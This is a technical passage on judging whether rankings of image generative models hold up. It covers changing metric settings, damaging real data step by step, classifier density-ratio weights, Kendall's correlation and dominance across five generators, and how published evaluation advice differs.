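Repeated sampling does not reveal bias or variation between training runs. Bias can produce the same wrong order every time, as it did in all 100 repetitions of the FID example by Bińkowski and colleagues. Repeating the comparison at a second sample size helps to expose it. Measuring variation between training runs requires retraining. Where that is impractical, a published estimate can serve as a rough guide, such as the 1.3% that Dufour and colleagues suggest for FID.

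A permutation test, such as the one Hung recommends, doesn't replace these repeats. A small p-value means only that a generator differs from the real data. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* points out that every generator does in practice, and that any test will detect the difference with enough samples. Two generators can therefore both fail the test decisively even though one is much better.

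### Changing the settings and damaging real data

Now change one setting at a time and record which pairs of generators change order. The settings to try are k, the radius, the bandwidth, the encoder and the scaling of the features. Vashist and colleagues published enough results to do part of this for Priming-L and iMF-XL/2:

| Features and k | Precision, Priming-L | Precision, iMF-XL/2 | Fidelity distance, Priming-L | Fidelity distance, iMF-XL/2 |
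|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, k = 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 33.38 | 33.72 |
| Unscaled, k = 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 34.28 | 34.62 |
| Scaled, k = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 60.66 | 61.67 |
| Scaled, k = 3 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 62.28 | 63.29 |

iMF-XL/2 has higher precision than Priming-L with unscaled features. With scaled features, the two tie at k = 1 and Priming-L is slightly ahead at k = 3. An evaluator should therefore call the precision comparison a tie. Priming-L has the better fidelity distance every time, though only by 1% to 2%.

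Testing a metric on real data alone doesn't show whether a ranking depends on the encoder. Vashist and colleagues increased a set of real photographs from 10,000 to 50,000 and found that coverage distance fell with all five encoders they tried, by 9% for Inception-v3 and by 11% to 14% for four sizes of DINOv2. It also fell by 9% to 10% with five formulas for the distance between two feature vectors. They conclude that the metric's behaviour doesn't depend on the encoder. The test shows that the metric changes in the right direction with each encoder, but two encoders can both pass it and still rank two generators differently.

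The test should include at least one metric from another family. Precision with a different k is still based on neighbourhood balls and has the weaknesses that all such metrics share. A Fréchet distance, a nearest-neighbour distance and a classifier test differ more in their weaknesses.

Before trusting any of these metrics, an evaluator should damage real data in steps and check that each metric's score gets worse as the damage increases. The damage should resemble the fault named at the start. Someone worried about missing types, for example, should remove classes rather than blur images, because a metric that responds to blur may not respond to a missing class.

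The second noise test by Vashist and colleagues gives an example of a failure. They damaged 5,000 photographs from LAION, a large web collection, and scored them with DINOv2 features at k = 3. As the noise level rose from 0.10 to 0.225, Fidelity distance rose from 31.4 to 35.0, but Precision and Recall both stayed at 1.00 and Coverage fell only from 1.00 to 0.99. However, as in their ImageNet test, every damaged photograph had its original in the reference set, which makes the test unusually easy for the ball scores to fail.

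Damage tests can also express a gap between generators as a visible amount of image damage. With the same k and encoder, Priming-L's fidelity distance is 1.6 higher than DiT-XL/2's. In the LAION test, raising the noise level from 0.10 to about 0.16 increased the distance by the same amount. The comparison is rough because the photographs differ.

### Finding the samples behind a gap

Once a gap has survived these checks, the next step is to find the samples that cause it. This is easy for fidelity and coverage distance, because each is an average over individual items that can be sorted. Vashist and colleagues did this for Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2, with 1,000 images per class. Both models produced much better cheeseburgers than hot-air balloons, and iMF-XL/2 did better than Drifting-L in the classes they show. If a gap comes from only a few classes, the claim should be about those classes.

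An image can be far from real photographs without being bad. For all four models that Vashist and colleagues compared in this way, the images farthest from real photographs had cluttered compositions. Real cluttered scenes may also be far from other photographs, because there are so many ways to arrange them, so it helps to check how far held-out photographs of the same class are from their nearest neighbours.

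Fréchet distances don't split into one contribution per image. A classifier can help here. Train it on equal numbers of real and generated items, and let C(x) be the probability it gives that x is real. Then

w(x) = C(x) / (1 − C(x))

estimates the density of the real data at x divided by that of the generator. A large w marks a region where the generator produces too few samples, and a small w marks one where it produces too many. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* recommends this method for locating faults. It also suggests a check on the classifier, which is to weight the generated samples by w and see whether each variable then has the same distribution as in the real data.

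Computing w for the real items as well as the generated ones makes missing modes easier to detect. If a generator drops a mode with 10% of the data and is otherwise perfect, every generated sample has a weight of 0.9, which looks almost ideal, but the real items from the missing mode have enormous weights. With an ideal classifier, the average weight of the generated samples is 1 minus the share of the data that the generator can't produce, so an average of 0.9 would mean that it misses 10% of the data.

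### Kendall's correlation and dominance

With n generators there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If two metrics put S pairs in the same order and R pairs in opposite orders, Kendall's rank correlation between the metrics is

τ = (S − R) / (n(n − 1)/2).

It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. A tie adds to neither S nor R.

One generator dominates another if it is at least as good on every chosen metric and better on at least one. Kendall's correlation summarises how much two metrics disagree, while dominance identifies the pairs of generators whose order none of the chosen metrics reverses.

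Five generators from the benchmark by Vashist and colleagues serve as a small example. FID ranks them in the order Priming-L, Drifting-L, iMF-XL/2, DiT-XL/2 (with 250 steps) and StyleGAN-XL. The table shows the better generator in each of the ten pairs. Fidelity distance and coverage distance share a column because they rank the generators in the same order.

| Pair | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Fidelity and coverage distance | Order kept? |
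|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priming-L, Drifting-L | Priming-L | Priming-L | Priming-L | Yes |
| Priming-L, iMF-XL/2 | Priming-L | Priming-L | Priming-L | Yes |
| Priming-L, DiT-XL/2 | Priming-L | Priming-L | DiT-XL/2 | No |
| Priming-L, StyleGAN-XL | Priming-L | Priming-L | Priming-L | Yes |
| Drifting-L, iMF-XL/2 | Drifting-L | iMF-XL/2 | iMF-XL/2 | No |
| Drifting-L, DiT-XL/2 | Drifting-L | DiT-XL/2 | DiT-XL/2 | No |
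| Drifting-L, StyleGAN-XL | Drifting-L | Drifting-L | Drifting-L | Yes |
| iMF-XL/2, DiT-XL/2 | iMF-XL/2 | DiT-XL/2 | DiT-XL/2 | No |
| iMF-XL/2, StyleGAN-XL | iMF-XL/2 | iMF-XL/2 | iMF-XL/2 | Yes |
| DiT-XL/2, StyleGAN-XL | DiT-XL/2 | DiT-XL/2 | DiT-XL/2 | Yes |

Six of the ten pairs keep their order under all four metrics. FID agrees with fidelity distance on six pairs and disagrees on four, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. FD-DINOv2 agrees with fidelity distance on nine and disagrees on one, so τ = 0.8.

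Five generators are too few for τ to be precise. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, five have a τ of at least 0.8 with any given order, but 49 have a τ of at least 0.2, so FID does little better here than a random ranking.

The result also depends on which generators are compared, because adding a few obviously weak models to a benchmark can make almost any two metrics appear to agree. StyleGAN-XL ranks last on every metric and is in four of the six stable pairs. Without it, FID's correlation with fidelity distance drops to −0.33 and FD-DINOv2's to 0.67.

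### Which claims about the five models stand

StyleGAN-XL is the weakest of the five models, since each of the others dominates it. DiT-XL/2 has the narrowest of these wins, with an FID of 1.92 against 2.09. The signal-to-noise ratio of that difference is about 3, the smallest of any comparison in the table, but the other three metrics separate the two models by wide margins.

Priming-L dominates Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2. It leads Drifting-L by a large margin on every metric. It also leads iMF-XL/2 by a large margin on both Fréchet distances, but by only 1% on fidelity distance and 0.5% on coverage distance, and either model may have the higher Precision. The safest reading is that Priming-L matches the overall distribution better than iMF-XL/2, while the two models' individual images are about equally close to real photographs.

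No single model is best across these metrics, because no model dominates either Priming-L or DiT-XL/2. Priming-L does better on both Fréchet distances, and DiT-XL/2 does better on both nearest-neighbour distances. This split remains at k = 3 and with scaled features, so it isn't due to one particular setting.

Drifting-L's second place doesn't survive a change of metric either, because it depends entirely on FID. FID disagrees with all the other metrics in three of the four unstable pairs, so an evaluator who had ruled out Inception-v3 in advance would have found nine of the ten pairs stable. The human ratings that Stein and colleagues collected in 2023 were already a good reason to rule it out for ImageNet. Dropping FID only after seeing this table would be harder to defend.

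### Where the published advice differs

The checklist by Räisä and colleagues is the most specific about which metric to choose. It has eight questions about the evaluation. It rates all current metrics as bad in three cases: when the evaluator wants to know whether a model is good in absolute terms, when a difference in one dimension among many matters, and when the metric must distinguish continuous values from whole numbers. Other answers narrow the choice. For example, if robustness to outliers matters, the checklist advises against Precision, Recall and symmetric Precision. If several metrics remain, it recommends computing all of them to see whether they lead to the same conclusion.

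Some of the checklist's advice is too coarse for a particular fault. Its preferred metrics for missing, merged or invented modes are Precision, probabilistic precision and probabilistic recall, but only probabilistic recall measures diversity. Someone concerned only with missing modes could also use Coverage, which passed both checks in which modes disappeared. Coverage isn't on the list because it failed the checks on merged and invented modes.

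O'Bray and colleagues focus more on setting up a metric than on choosing between metrics. When several kinds of damage could guide the choice of kernel and bandwidth, they suggest using the one most meaningful for the field, or the average correlation across all of them if none stands out. Their other remedy, the training–test baseline, partly addresses Räisä and colleagues' objection to absolute judgements. It shows what a nearly perfect score looks like on a given data set, but not how far from that score a generator can be and still be useful.

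Most of the advice Oberski and colleagues give for data on curved spaces also applies to other data. They recommend using two types of metric and stating the distance and the bandwidth rule as part of the metric. They also advise testing kernel discrepancy on data with added noise before relying on it in high dimensions.

*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* is more favourable to kernel discrepancy, preferring it to Fréchet distances because its unbiased estimators have known statistical behaviour, which makes valid p-values possible. The two positions are compatible because a valid test rarely raises a false alarm but can still miss a real difference, as kernel discrepancy did in the high-dimensional noise test. It is reasonable to use kernel discrepancy for its statistical properties and run the noise test as well.

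The physics article also goes furthest in showing how to find where a generator fails. It combines overall scores with classifier weights and direct checks of known laws, such as the conservation of energy. A generator can match the data on average and still break such a law in individual samples. The article's advice reflects a field with many exact laws, and there are few comparable rules for checking generators of photographs.

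### Two objections

Agreement between metrics proves little if they share a flaw. In the five-model example, three of the four metrics use DINOv2, so none of the three will detect a defect that DINOv2 doesn't capture. Fidelity and coverage distance are also computed from the same table of distances between images, so their perfect agreement on these five models is much weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated metrics would be.

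All four metrics also give better scores here to models that copy training images, because their reference images come from the training set. Adding more metrics with the same reference set wouldn't help, so the procedure uses held-out data. Räisä and colleagues describe a similar problem with the twelve scores they tested, which all rely on straight-line distances and all missed a large shift in one coordinate among many.

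It is best to choose metrics that are likely to fail for different reasons, and to include in the damage tests any flaw that all of them are suspected of missing. If every metric gives a set of copied images a good score, their agreement is not evidence against copying. An outside criterion, such as human ratings or performance on a real task, is better still. Without one, a stable ranking means only that the order doesn't depend on the differences between the metrics used.

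The opposite objection is that no ranking ever survives, because a determined reader can always find a metric that disagrees. This is partly true. Suppose one generator really is better, and each of ten metrics independently ranks it first 90% of the time. All ten will rank it first only 35% of the time. If every metric had to agree, adding more metrics would eventually lead us to reject every claim.

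A disagreement should therefore count only if the metric measures something the user needs, responds to the relevant damage and gives the same order when its settings change. Precision with unscaled features ranks iMF-XL/2 above Priming-L, but scaling the features removes or reverses the difference, so this result fails the last condition. The disagreement over Priming-L and DiT-XL/2 meets that condition. For that pair, an evaluator should report which metrics favour each model and leave the choice to the user.
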